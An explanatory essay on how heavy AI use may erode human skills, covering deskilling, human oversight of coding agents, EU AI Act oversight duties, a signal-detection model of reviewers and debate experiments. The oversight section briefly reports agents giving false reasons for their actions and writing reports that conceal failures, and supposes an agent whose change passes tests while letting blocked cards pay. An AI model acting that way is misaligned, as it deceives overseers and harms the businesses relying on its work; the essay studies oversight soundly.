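# Preserving Human Cognitive Capacities When AI Does Most Intellectual Work

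## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write a large share of new software, and they draft reports, analyse data and run experiments for people who used to do these things themselves. People maintain many mental abilities by using them, and acquire others by struggling with tasks they cannot yet do. When AI does the work instead, some of those abilities may fade or never form. Psychologists, engineers, teachers and philosophers study which abilities AI use puts at risk, and disagree about how much losing them would matter.

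The employer of a hypothetical programmer with ten years' experience gives her a coding agent, a system that writes, runs and corrects code on its own from requests in ordinary English. At first she types most of the code and lets the agent fill the gaps. Later she describes what a feature should do, the agent writes several hundred lines, and she reads them, runs the tests and approves the change. One morning a payment service fails while the agent is offline. She opens a file she approved in the spring and can follow each line, but she cannot write the repair.

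She is hypothetical, but some people already work as she does. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its own Claude models, quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. Another remark describes days when everything breaks for no reason the speaker can see: "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Neither remark proves that anyone has lost an ability. Someone who hasn't written code for five months may still be able to write it well.

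The programmer's job has become *human oversight*, which means monitoring an AI system with the ability to correct, stop or overrule it. Doing this well requires *situation awareness*, or knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. It also requires *metacognition*, or judging one's own knowledge, ability and thinking, because a reviewer who does not realise she has misunderstood a change has no reason to hold it back.

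### How much of the work AI now does

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. The count covers lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because automatic generators, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. But lines of code are a crude proxy for intellectual work. A thousand routine lines can take less thought than one decision about how to store customer records, and Anthropic warns that the measure favours quantity over quality.

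Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, comes closer to measuring who does the thinking. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its research and development tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude reached at least the next level down, where the AI does large chunks under close human direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

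According to the same post, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these went on to a human. The staff who assign the agents' tasks also supervise them, but nobody reads most of what the agents do.

Both headline figures come from Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving,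 not the share of work that Claude does. According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed most of the current gain to AI. Anthropic staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people and less from fully autonomous contributions, which fits the picture of a workforce that directs and reviews. Outsiders cannot check much of this, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

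Programming at an AI company is also an extreme case. A January 2026 study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in American projects on GitHub, the main public store of software, and less in other countries. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how customers use Claude, shows usage concentrated in certain tasks, most of them related to coding. So we can infer little from the 80% figure about law, medicine or school essays. Still, AI is very widely used outside programming. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a critique of what AI safety research leaves out, cites a report by OpenAI and the US National Bureau of Economic Research which found that ChatGPT had 700 million users by mid-2025 and that about 70% of the traffic was unrelated to work. Practical guidance was among the leading uses.

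### What a person can lose

That morning, the programmer could not use a *skill*, a learned ability to do a particular kind of task well. Skills fade without practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard stress that the fading is gradual and usually partial. It can also be narrow, so she may still write database queries as well as ever.

A *cognitive capacity* is a general mental ability, such as attention, reasoning or judgement, that many tasks draw on, so giving up one task does less damage to it. The programmer still plans projects, argues with colleagues and checks her tax return, all of which exercise her reasoning. To lose a capacity, a person would presumably have to give up mental effort in many more activities, and evidence that a skill has declined is not yet evidence that a capacity has. For instance, the finding that endoscopists did worse at colonoscopies after regular work with AI is about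 a skill, and doesn't show whether their attention suffered in general.

Her *knowledge* of the payment service is separate from her coding skill. It includes why the service retries a failed charge three times and which old customers depend on a quirk that looks like a bug. She can forget these facts, or remember them perfectly and still be wrong because the agent rewrote the service in June. She would need to read the changes to correct this, since more coding practice wouldn't update what she knows about the service.

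*Dispositions*, such as persistence, are the tendencies that govern whether people use the abilities they have. Suppose the programmer could trace the fault in two hours of patient work, but a year of getting answers in thirty seconds has made her inclined to give up after ten minutes. She still has the skill but gets no benefit from it. A test in which she had to finish without the agent would show no loss, so researchers who care about dispositions have to observe what people do when they have a choice.

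Her junior colleague joined last year, has used the agent since his first day, and has never repaired a payment service by hand. Her problem is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill because its holder no longer practises it. His is *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. On the morning of the failure they look equally helpless, but she may recover her skill with some practice, whereas he never had it. She can also compare herself with what she used to manage, while he has no such baseline. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after a period of AI use, but to detect never-skilling they must compare learners who had AI with learners who did not. *Unaided practice*, doing a task regularly without AI to keep the skill, is a remedy for her problem, but he needs to be taught the skill first.

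Handing work to a machine isn't necessarily a mistake. *Cognitive offloading* is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, as people do with shopping lists. Chalkidis and Søgaard, following the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, define it more narrowly, by how much it reduces the load on working memory, but the idea is the same. *Cognitive surrender* is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. A programmer who lets an agent write a function and then tries hard to break it has offloaded the writing but still judges the result herself. If she writes every line herself but asks a chatbot whether the design is safe and accepts its yes without checking, she has surrendered an important judgement despite doing most of the work.

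*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It causes harm only when the system errs, whereas surrender can happen even when the answer is right. The usual remedy proposed for both is *friction*, a deliberate step or delay in an interface that makes the user think before accepting an AI's output. For example, a review screen might prompt the programmer to write down what a change does before it shows her the agent's summary.

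Chalkidis and Søgaard distinguish over-trust, an attitude in which confidence exceeds what the system can do, from over-reliance, a habit of delegating at the expense of one's own abilities. Better AI would help with over-trust but not over-reliance. If the coding agent became nearly flawless, the programmer would be right to trust it, but she would keep losing the ability to write the code, probably faster, since she would have fewer reasons to step in.

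### Why a language model differs from a calculator

The calculator is the standard reply to worries of this kind. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat it as offloading that does little or no harm to the user's abilities, but they have in mind adults who already know how to do arithmetic. A child who gets a calculator before learning arithmetic may never learn it, which would be a case of never-skilling.

Devices differ in how much of a task they leave to the user. Someone comparing two mortgages with a calculator has to decide that the total cost over the term is what matters, find the rates and fees, set up the calculation, and notice if the result is absurd. The calculator does only the arithmetic. Satellite navigation takes over more, because it picks the route, but the driver still chooses the destination and soon finds out whether she has reached it. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous manuscript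 submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, contrasts calculators, which offload arithmetic, and satellite navigation, which offloads navigation, with language models, which engage with open-ended reasoning, writing and analysis.

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that responds in ordinary language. The same borrower can paste both offers into one and ask which to take. She gets back a view of what matters, a calculation and a recommendation, and she can also ask for an assessment of whether the recommendation is sound. With earlier tools, she had to frame the problem herself (decide what the question was and what would count as a good answer) and judge the result. Now she can skip both, and the reply will read just as fluently if the framing is poor.

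Anthropic's account of its own engineering shows each of these steps passing from people to Claude. Engineers can give Claude an underspecified problem, stating the goal and leaving Claude to find the method. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company's statistics on whether Claude succeeded in a session also rely on another copy of Claude as the judge. By this account, the work left to people is mostly choosing goals, where Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's performance.

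One of its experiments tested a smaller version of that choice. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions at which the human researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude judge with access to the session's outcome rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, above the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Researchers evidently still contribute to the direction of the work, but a model can suggest a next step at every turn, and a tired researcher can accept it.

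*Cognitive Debt* borrows a name for this from Chiriatti and colleagues, who describe AI as a "System 0" that selects and arranges information before a person's quick intuition or slower analysis begins. Suppose the agent tells the programmer that the payment failure has two possible causes. She may weigh the two carefully and never think of a third. Testing her reasoning would not reveal the omission, because the agent narrowed the options before she started.

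The contrast with older tools has limits. People can use a language model as narrowly as a calculator, for a single operation such as renaming a variable or converting a date. Single-purpose tools also have drawbacks, and the manuscript cites research that links habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. But a tool that does one thing can directly displace only the practice people got from doing that thing themselves. With a language model, the user decides each time how much of a task to hand over, and handing over all of it is often the most convenient choice.

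### Three separate questions

Preserving human cognitive capacities raises three questions: what AI use does to people, what people need to be able to do, and what is valuable. Experiments and observation can address the first. The answer to the second depends on a person's role and on what happens when the AI fails. The third is an ethical question that no experiment settles. These questions are easy to confuse. For example, Chalkidis and Søgaard list both a lost ability to work without AI and a loss of the meaning people find in mastering something among the effects of over-reliance. A test can show that the ability is gone, but deciding whether anyone should mind the lost meaning requires an ethical argument.

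People can lose a skill without harm. Few programmers today could write the machine instructions their programs are translated into, but this does little harm because compilers do the translation reliably and a few specialists maintain the compilers. Similarly, if a study found that users of coding agents could no longer recall the syntax of a sorting routine, the effect would be real but possibly unimportant. Anthropic has used data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to ask whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. That question is about which skills people need, so measuring skill decline would not answer it. Even if people can direct a working agent, it would remain unclear what skills they need to take over when the agent fails, which is a different task.

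The opposite case, in which a needed skill disappears without anyone noticing, is more worrying. Employers and customers see the joint output of person and machine, which may improve while the person declines. The programmer in the example learned about her own decline only because two things failed on the same morning. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and interprets this as a sign that Claude's code works. It quite likely does, since Anthropic's models improved greatly over the same period on a fixed test of speeding up a training program. But the correction rate would also fall if the staff had become worse at spotting errors or had stopped looking. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

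Settling whether people need an ability does not settle what kind of value it has. Something has *instrumental value* if it is valuable as a means to something else, and *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake. The ability to repair a payment service probably has only instrumental value, and a perfectly reliable AI agent would remove most of it. The case is less clear when the programmer is at home and asks the same assistant whether to change jobs or how to vote. Those decisions involve *agency*, the ability to set one's own ends and act on reasons one understands and accepts, and *epistemic autonomy*, the ability to form beliefs through one's own judgement, including judgement about whom to trust. Taking a doctor's advice is compatible with epistemic autonomy if the patient has grounds for trusting the doctor, and the same could hold for an AI.

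Someone might want to keep these abilities even if the assistant's advice were always better than her own judgment. Her being right to want that doesn't show that AI use is eroding them, or that she needs them to keep her job. Some philosophers hold that a dependable tool can be part of its user's mind. On that view, the programmer and her agent, taken together, may not have lost any ability.

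## What a person must be able to do to oversee an AI system

Even if the programmer and her agent count as one mind for some purposes, to oversee the agent she must check it using her own abilities. Suppose she asks the agent to speed up a shop's checkout page. The agent finds that the page waits for the bank to confirm every card, so it changes the code to store each confirmation for ten minutes and reuse it. The page now loads quickly and all the tests pass, but a thief can keep using a stolen card for up to ten minutes after the bank blocks it.

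### The steps of the job

To catch this, the programmer first has to know the full goal, including what she didn't type. The company wants a faster page that still refuses blocked cards, but nobody wrote down the requirement about blocked cards because everyone took it for granted. She needs to know the business well enough to recognise that requirement, and she needs the judgement to tell which unstated requirements matter for this change.

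She then needs situation awareness to follow what the agent is doing. She sees that the agent has edited the code that handles bank responses, understands that the shop will now accept an old answer, and predicts what will happen when a card's status changes in the meantime. Seeing the edit takes attention, understanding it takes skill at reading code, and predicting its effect also takes knowledge of how payments work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even a single approval puts a heavy load on working memory, because the overseer has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan, progress, past actions and possible side effects. The relevant details are scattered across reasoning traces, tool calls and files, and the agent produces them faster than most people can read.

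Next she has to notice that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, describes this as a search for cues and identifies two ways the search can fail. The cue may be hidden or arrive too late, or the overseer may be unable to recognise it when she sees it. Here the cue is a storage time of 600 seconds, on one line among several hundred. It is visible, but she will stop at it only if she knows that a bank's confirmation can go out of date.

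Finding out why something is wrong takes diagnostic skill. The programmer has to guess the cause, work out what else would be true if the guess were right, and check. In software this is called debugging, and in some experiments, people who learned with AI were worse at it. Asking the agent for the cause is quicker but less dependable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

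The overseer will rarely be certain when deciding whether to intervene. She needs judgement to weigh the delay and annoyance to colleagues from holding back a good change against the possibly much greater harm of letting a bad one through. She also needs metacognition to know how far to trust her own suspicion. Her dispositions matter too, because an overseer who dislikes conflict may see the problem and approve the change anyway.

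Finally, she has to correct the work or take over. To correct it, she may only need to give the agent a precise instruction, such as that a stored confirmation must expire when the bank blocks the card. To take over, she has to write the code herself, a skill the programmer lacked on the morning the agent was offline. Takeovers are especially hard because they tend to come without warning after a long spell of watching. People who move from doing a task to monitoring it lose track of its state, which human-factors researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*, and they have to rebuild their understanding of the situation before they can do anything useful. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related pattern as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to handle what a system can't do as it does more by itself.

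Few jobs require one person to do all six steps. Someone who watches a factory robot can press the stop button and call an engineer. But if the payment service stops, the shop can't take payments, so someone on call must be able to repair it. That person doesn't have to be the one who approved the change. If an organisation splits the steps between people, fewer of them need to maintain the rarer skills.

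### The conditions of effective oversight, and Article 14

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions for a person to achieve this, each necessary and all four together sufficient.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button gives someone causal power unless it is broken or others routinely ignore it. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions are available and what each would do. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Overseers may lack it if they are exhausted or if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* are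 those that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risk. Without them, someone who oversees a university admissions system could use the other three to disadvantage applicants of a race he dislikes.

Most of the programmer's six steps, from knowing the goal to finding the cause, fall under epistemic access. Deciding to intervene depends on self-control and fitting intentions, and making the correction depends on causal power. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the definition, reasoning that it only makes people more likely to meet the conditions. But losing a skill can still affect whether someone meets them. A programmer who can no longer write the repair has lost some causal power, at least while the agent is offline, and if she could no longer read the code, she would lose epistemic access too. Sterz and colleagues also list domain expertise as an influence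 on oversight and link it to both causal power and epistemic access. For example, physicians who know a disease well can better tell when a system has misdiagnosed it.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, an employer cannot make the programmer responsible for a change just by requiring her to sign it. Overseers seem to share this intuition. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

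The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 places the duty mainly on the system's provider, who must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things. In the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, which Sterz and colleagues quote, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
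- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system correspond to epistemic access. Overriding and stopping it correspond to causal power and self-control. The law has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions because it addresses conduct rather than motives, although heavy fines give companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues find the law's list of abilities uneven. It names only one of many biases, covers stop buttons in concrete terms but understanding only vaguely, and omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand as well as its outputs.

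The article also deals mostly with what the system must make possible. A provider could satisfy it with a clear display and a working stop button, then sell the system to a hospital whose staff have forgotten how to read scans. A separate provision, Article 26(2), requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As Sterz and colleagues present them, neither provision sets a rate at which overseers must catch errors.

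These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Many guides still give August 2026 as the starting date. Most systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough of it, but now have to take measures to support its development.

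### Lost skill and excess trust

An overseer may let a harmful action through because she cannot tell it from a harmless one, or because she is too reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a separate measure for each problem.

Suppose that each action gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is, measured on a numerical scale. Her impressions average −d′/2 for harmless actions and +d′/2 for harmful ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, d′ ("d-prime"), measures her ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and at d′ = 0 she is guessing. She objects whenever her impression exceeds a threshold, c, so c measures her reluctance to object. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses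 this version of the theory to model people who work with an automated classifier.

The share of harmful actions that she objects to, H, and the share of harmless actions that she objects to, F, are then:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions in a day, 20 of them harmful. A good overseer with d′ = 2 and c = 0.5 has H = Φ(0.5), or about 69%, and F = Φ(−1.5), or about 6.7%. She catches about 14 of the 20 harmful actions and raises about 65 false alarms. The table compares her with an overseer who has lost skill, one who has become too trusting, and one who approves everything without looking.

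| Overseer | d′ | c | Harmful actions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and fairly wary | 2 | 0.5 | 14 | 65 | 93% |
| Less skilled | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 155 | 83% |
| Skilled but too trusting | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 98% |
| Approves everything | – | – | 0 | 0 | 98% |

The less skilled overseer needs training or practice. Being more suspicious would not fix her problem, because to catch 14 harmful actions again she would have to lower c to 0, and she would then raise about 300 false alarms, which no employer would tolerate for long. More practice would do little for the trusting overseer, who can already tell harmful actions from harmless ones. She needs a reason to object more readily, such as accurate information about how often the agent fails. Making it easier to object may also help. Sterz and colleagues point out that people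 who must file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it, which would raise c even if their trust had not changed.

An employer who looked only at the last column would draw the wrong conclusion. The trusting overseer scores best there despite missing 14 harmful actions, and someone who does no work scores the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI advice on these grounds, because it usually measures accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. Those measures don't show whether a design has changed the evidence people require.

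Identifying an overseer's problem requires knowing both how often she misses errors and how often she objects to sound actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output. If H is the share of planted errors she objects to, F is the share of sound actions she objects to, and z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. An overseer who objects to half of the planted errors and 16% of the sound actions has d′ = 1 and c = 0.5, so her problem is skill. With only 20 planted errors, though, luck could easily explain the difference between catching 14 and catching 10, so a fair test needs more planted errors or a longer run.

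How much reluctance is too much depends on the stakes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from how common the signal is, how large d′ is, and how bad the two errors are relative to each other. In the model used here, the threshold that minimises expected loss is c = ln(R/K)/d′, where R is the number of harmless actions for every harmful one and K is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 49 harmless actions for every harmful one and d′ = 2, a threshold of 0.5 is best if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 1.5 is best if it is about 2.4 times as bad. So the overseer in the third row is too trusting only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

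The formula implies that the best threshold for overseeing a safer system lets through a larger share of its harmful actions. Suppose the agent improves until only 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful, while the overseer's skill and the consequences of her errors stay the same. Her best threshold rises from 0.5 to about 1.66, and she then catches only about a quarter of the remaining harmful actions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a compatible result for people who take advice from an AI. Accepting more of the advice improves their performance when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can hurt it when the AI is less accurate.

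The model is greatly simplified. It uses one level for the overseer's skill at judging every kind of action, but the programmer may be good at spotting security holes and poor at spotting stale data. It also assumes she looks at each action and forms an impression, which someone in a state of cognitive surrender doesn't do.

### Checking work one could not produce

People can sometimes judge work that they could not do themselves, and if they could do so reliably, the loss of production skills would matter less to oversight. For example, a shopkeeper who has never written code can order a test in which the bank blocks a card and someone then tries to pay with it. If the payment goes through, the change is bad, and the shopkeeper needs no opinion about how to store confirmations. This works when the failure has an effect she can observe and she thinks to look for it. Production skill tends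 to matter for the second requirement, because people who have built payment systems know which failures to expect. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts when checking for failures, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code remains concentrated among experienced developers.

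AI might also help the judge. In *debate*, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would not have found alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with people who were not experts in the subjects under debate. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and each offered one true and one false statement. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as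 that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The judges chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again.

With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. This favours debate over a lone adviser, but random guessing would score 50% on these questions, and judges who had read a debate still chose wrongly more than four times in ten. The benefit may also be narrow. When the researchers tested judges on a related question that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as transfer, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The study collected 507 human judgements across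 five experiments, so most of its results rest on fairly small groups.

Pooling several people's judgments by weighted voting helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Replacing people with weaker AI judges did not work reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%. Carro and colleagues cite earlier findings that debate doesn't consistently beat a judge answering the question directly unless the debaters have information the judge lacks, and that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

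Judges in a debate must be able to follow two lines of argument, compare them, and notice when a debater has dodged a point. They must also be willing to change their minds, but they don't need to be able to produce the answer themselves. Metacognition appears to matter too, because judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often. An organisation that still has experts could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to those experts.

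One of these set-ups didn't let people use another ability, checking claims against evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19 using only the arguments of AI systems. The systems could refer to evidence, but the judges couldn't read the underlying articles. The programmer can open the file or run a test, if she still knows how. Debate also doesn't cover the first and last steps of her job. Someone has to ask whether blocked cards will still fail before two AI systems can argue about it, and the code still has to be repaired afterwards.

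### Whether people were ever good at this

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raised a more basic objection in 2022. According to Sterz and colleagues, he examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which call for human discretion in automated decisions, and compared them with the evidence on how people perform. The evidence does not show that people can reliably combine their abilities with a system's to reach better decisions than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs and override right ones. Requiring human oversight may therefore do little except make a flawed system look legitimate. Green wants institutions to take on more of the oversight, and to show that people can oversee a given system before anyone relies on them to do so. Other critics add that developers often build these systems because human experts make mistakes, and then appoint the same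 experts to supervise.

If this is right, worrying about lost oversight skills seems misplaced, because people never had enough of them. Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed. They cite studies in which people caught a system's errors, including a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores. Better design has also helped. In one approach, the machine gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely.

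Their other reply is that nobody can tell whether oversight works without first defining when it is effective. Many recorded failures involved people who lacked time, information or authority, so these failures may be better evidence about those jobs than about human limits. This is partly fair, but if every failure counts as proof that some condition was missing, no evidence could count against oversight. Green's demand for evidence in advance is a good safeguard against this, and planted errors are one way to provide that evidence. Mitchell and colleagues, who want to save human oversight, agree with him that it shouldn't be presumed to work just because a person is present. Poor performance by human overseers would not show that AI can do without them, although some people expect AI to make human oversight unnecessary.

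Green's objection weakens one argument for preserving skills. Skill is at most one of several things an overseer needs, and more of it will not help much when people fail because they trust the system too much or have no power to stop it.

### Too much to read

Even a skilled overseer can fail when there is too much work to check. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

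The company came close to its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and their number had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received substantive review, which He and colleagues define as review with at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%.

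The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting. Together, the growth in volume and the fall in substantive review roughly quadrupled the number of changes that went through without a written human comment. There is little sign that reviewers had stopped caring or forgotten how to review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

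Thinner review does not necessarily mean worse software. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about flat, as did the share that merged. But these measures miss many defects, including slow damage to the code that may take years to appear. An engineer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Other companies may see a smaller increase in code, because this one had many new codebases and set no limits on its engineers' spending on AI tools, which made large gains easier.

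The signal detection example shows why skill cannot make up for lost coverage. If the good overseer has time to read only 300 of the 1,000 actions and picks them at random, she catches about 4 harmful actions instead of 14. Even if she were infallible, she would catch about 6, no more than the overseer who read everything but trusted the agent too much.

An overseer could do better by choosing what to read. Sterz et al. suggest that tools could preselect outputs for review, as Anthropic's automated monitors already do when they select the few agent transcripts that reach a human. The overseer can then judge only what the filter passes on, so she also needs to know what kinds of failure it is likely to miss and to spend some time reading unflagged transcripts. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for depth of review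 as well as output, and keep track of code that people no longer read.

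## What a person must be able to do to run their own life

If AI agents never made mistakes, nobody would need to read their transcripts and the programmer could stop worrying about her debugging, but she would still have to run her own life. One evening she asks her assistant what she should do with the rest of her career. Drawing on years of her messages and good data about the job market, it recommends that she retrain as a physiotherapist, and she resigns the following week. Even if the advice is sound and she does well, whether the decision was hers or the assistant's depends on what she was able to do with the advice.

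### Raz's conditions and a test of ownership

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. He sets three conditions for such a life: the right mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The mental abilities include enough rationality to see what a goal requires and to plan for it. Raz illustrates the need for adequate options with two imagined people. A man trapped for life in a pit has enough food but can decide only when to eat, sleep or scratch. A woman on an island spends every waking moment escaping a wild animal. Neither has adequate options, because his choices are all trivial and hers all serve survival. Independence means freedom from coercion, which takes options away, and from manipulation, which distorts how a person forms preferences and reaches decisions.

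AI can make each condition easier or harder to meet. The assistant gave the programmer an option she hadn't thought of, but a company that earned commission from training colleges could have used the assistant to manipulate her. Losing cognitive capacities mainly affects the condition about mental abilities, for which Raz sets a fairly low threshold. He doesn't list every ability it includes, so we need a way to decide which ones to count.

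One test is to imagine that the programmer permanently loses an ability and a reliable AI supplies whatever that ability used to produce, then ask whether her choices could still be her own. They are her own, in the sense that matters for agency, if they serve goals she has set or accepted and she acts on reasons she understands and accepts.

People don't need to be able to do long division to run their own lives. Before resigning, a programmer needs to know how long her savings of £27,000 will last if she spends £1,800 a month. She can get the answer, 15 months, from a calculator and use it just as she would if she had worked it out herself. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks people are probably much worse at mental arithmetic than they were before calculators. If so, losing that skill has not reduced their agency.

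The ability to reconsider a goal passes the test. Without it, the programmer would keep training as a physiotherapist even after finding that she hated hospitals, because it would never occur to her to ask whether the goal was worth keeping. An AI could notice the problem and give her a more suitable goal, but that goal wouldn't be her own. She would pursue it only because the AI had replaced the old one, and she would be just as unable to question it.

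The test sets a minimum standard. A person passes if their choices are their own, and many people who pass still make foolish choices.

### Ends and reasons

A person must therefore be able to form and revise goals, though she doesn't have to invent them from nothing. Most people take theirs from parents, friends or a religion, and an AI can be another source. If a woman became a doctor because her mother was one, the choice can still be her own if she can ask whether medicine suits her and leave if it doesn't.

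She also has to understand reasons well enough to accept or reject them. The programmer needn't follow the statistics behind the recommendation, but she has to understand what it would achieve for her. If the assistant explains that she seems happiest when she helps people in person, she can reply that she wrote that in a job application and never meant it. If it gives her only a score of 94 out of 100 for physiotherapy, she has nothing to dispute. The assistant's track record gives her grounds to believe the score, but until she knows whether it measures income, enjoyment or usefulness to others, she can't tell whether it gives her a reason to change careers.

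### Judging whom to trust

Even if every AI were reliable, the programmer would need to judge whom to trust, because she would still deal with salespeople, politicians and friends, and would have to decide which questions to ask an AI at all. Without this ability, she would believe whichever source she heard from first, and even if all her beliefs were true, it would only be because she happened to hear from reliable sources.

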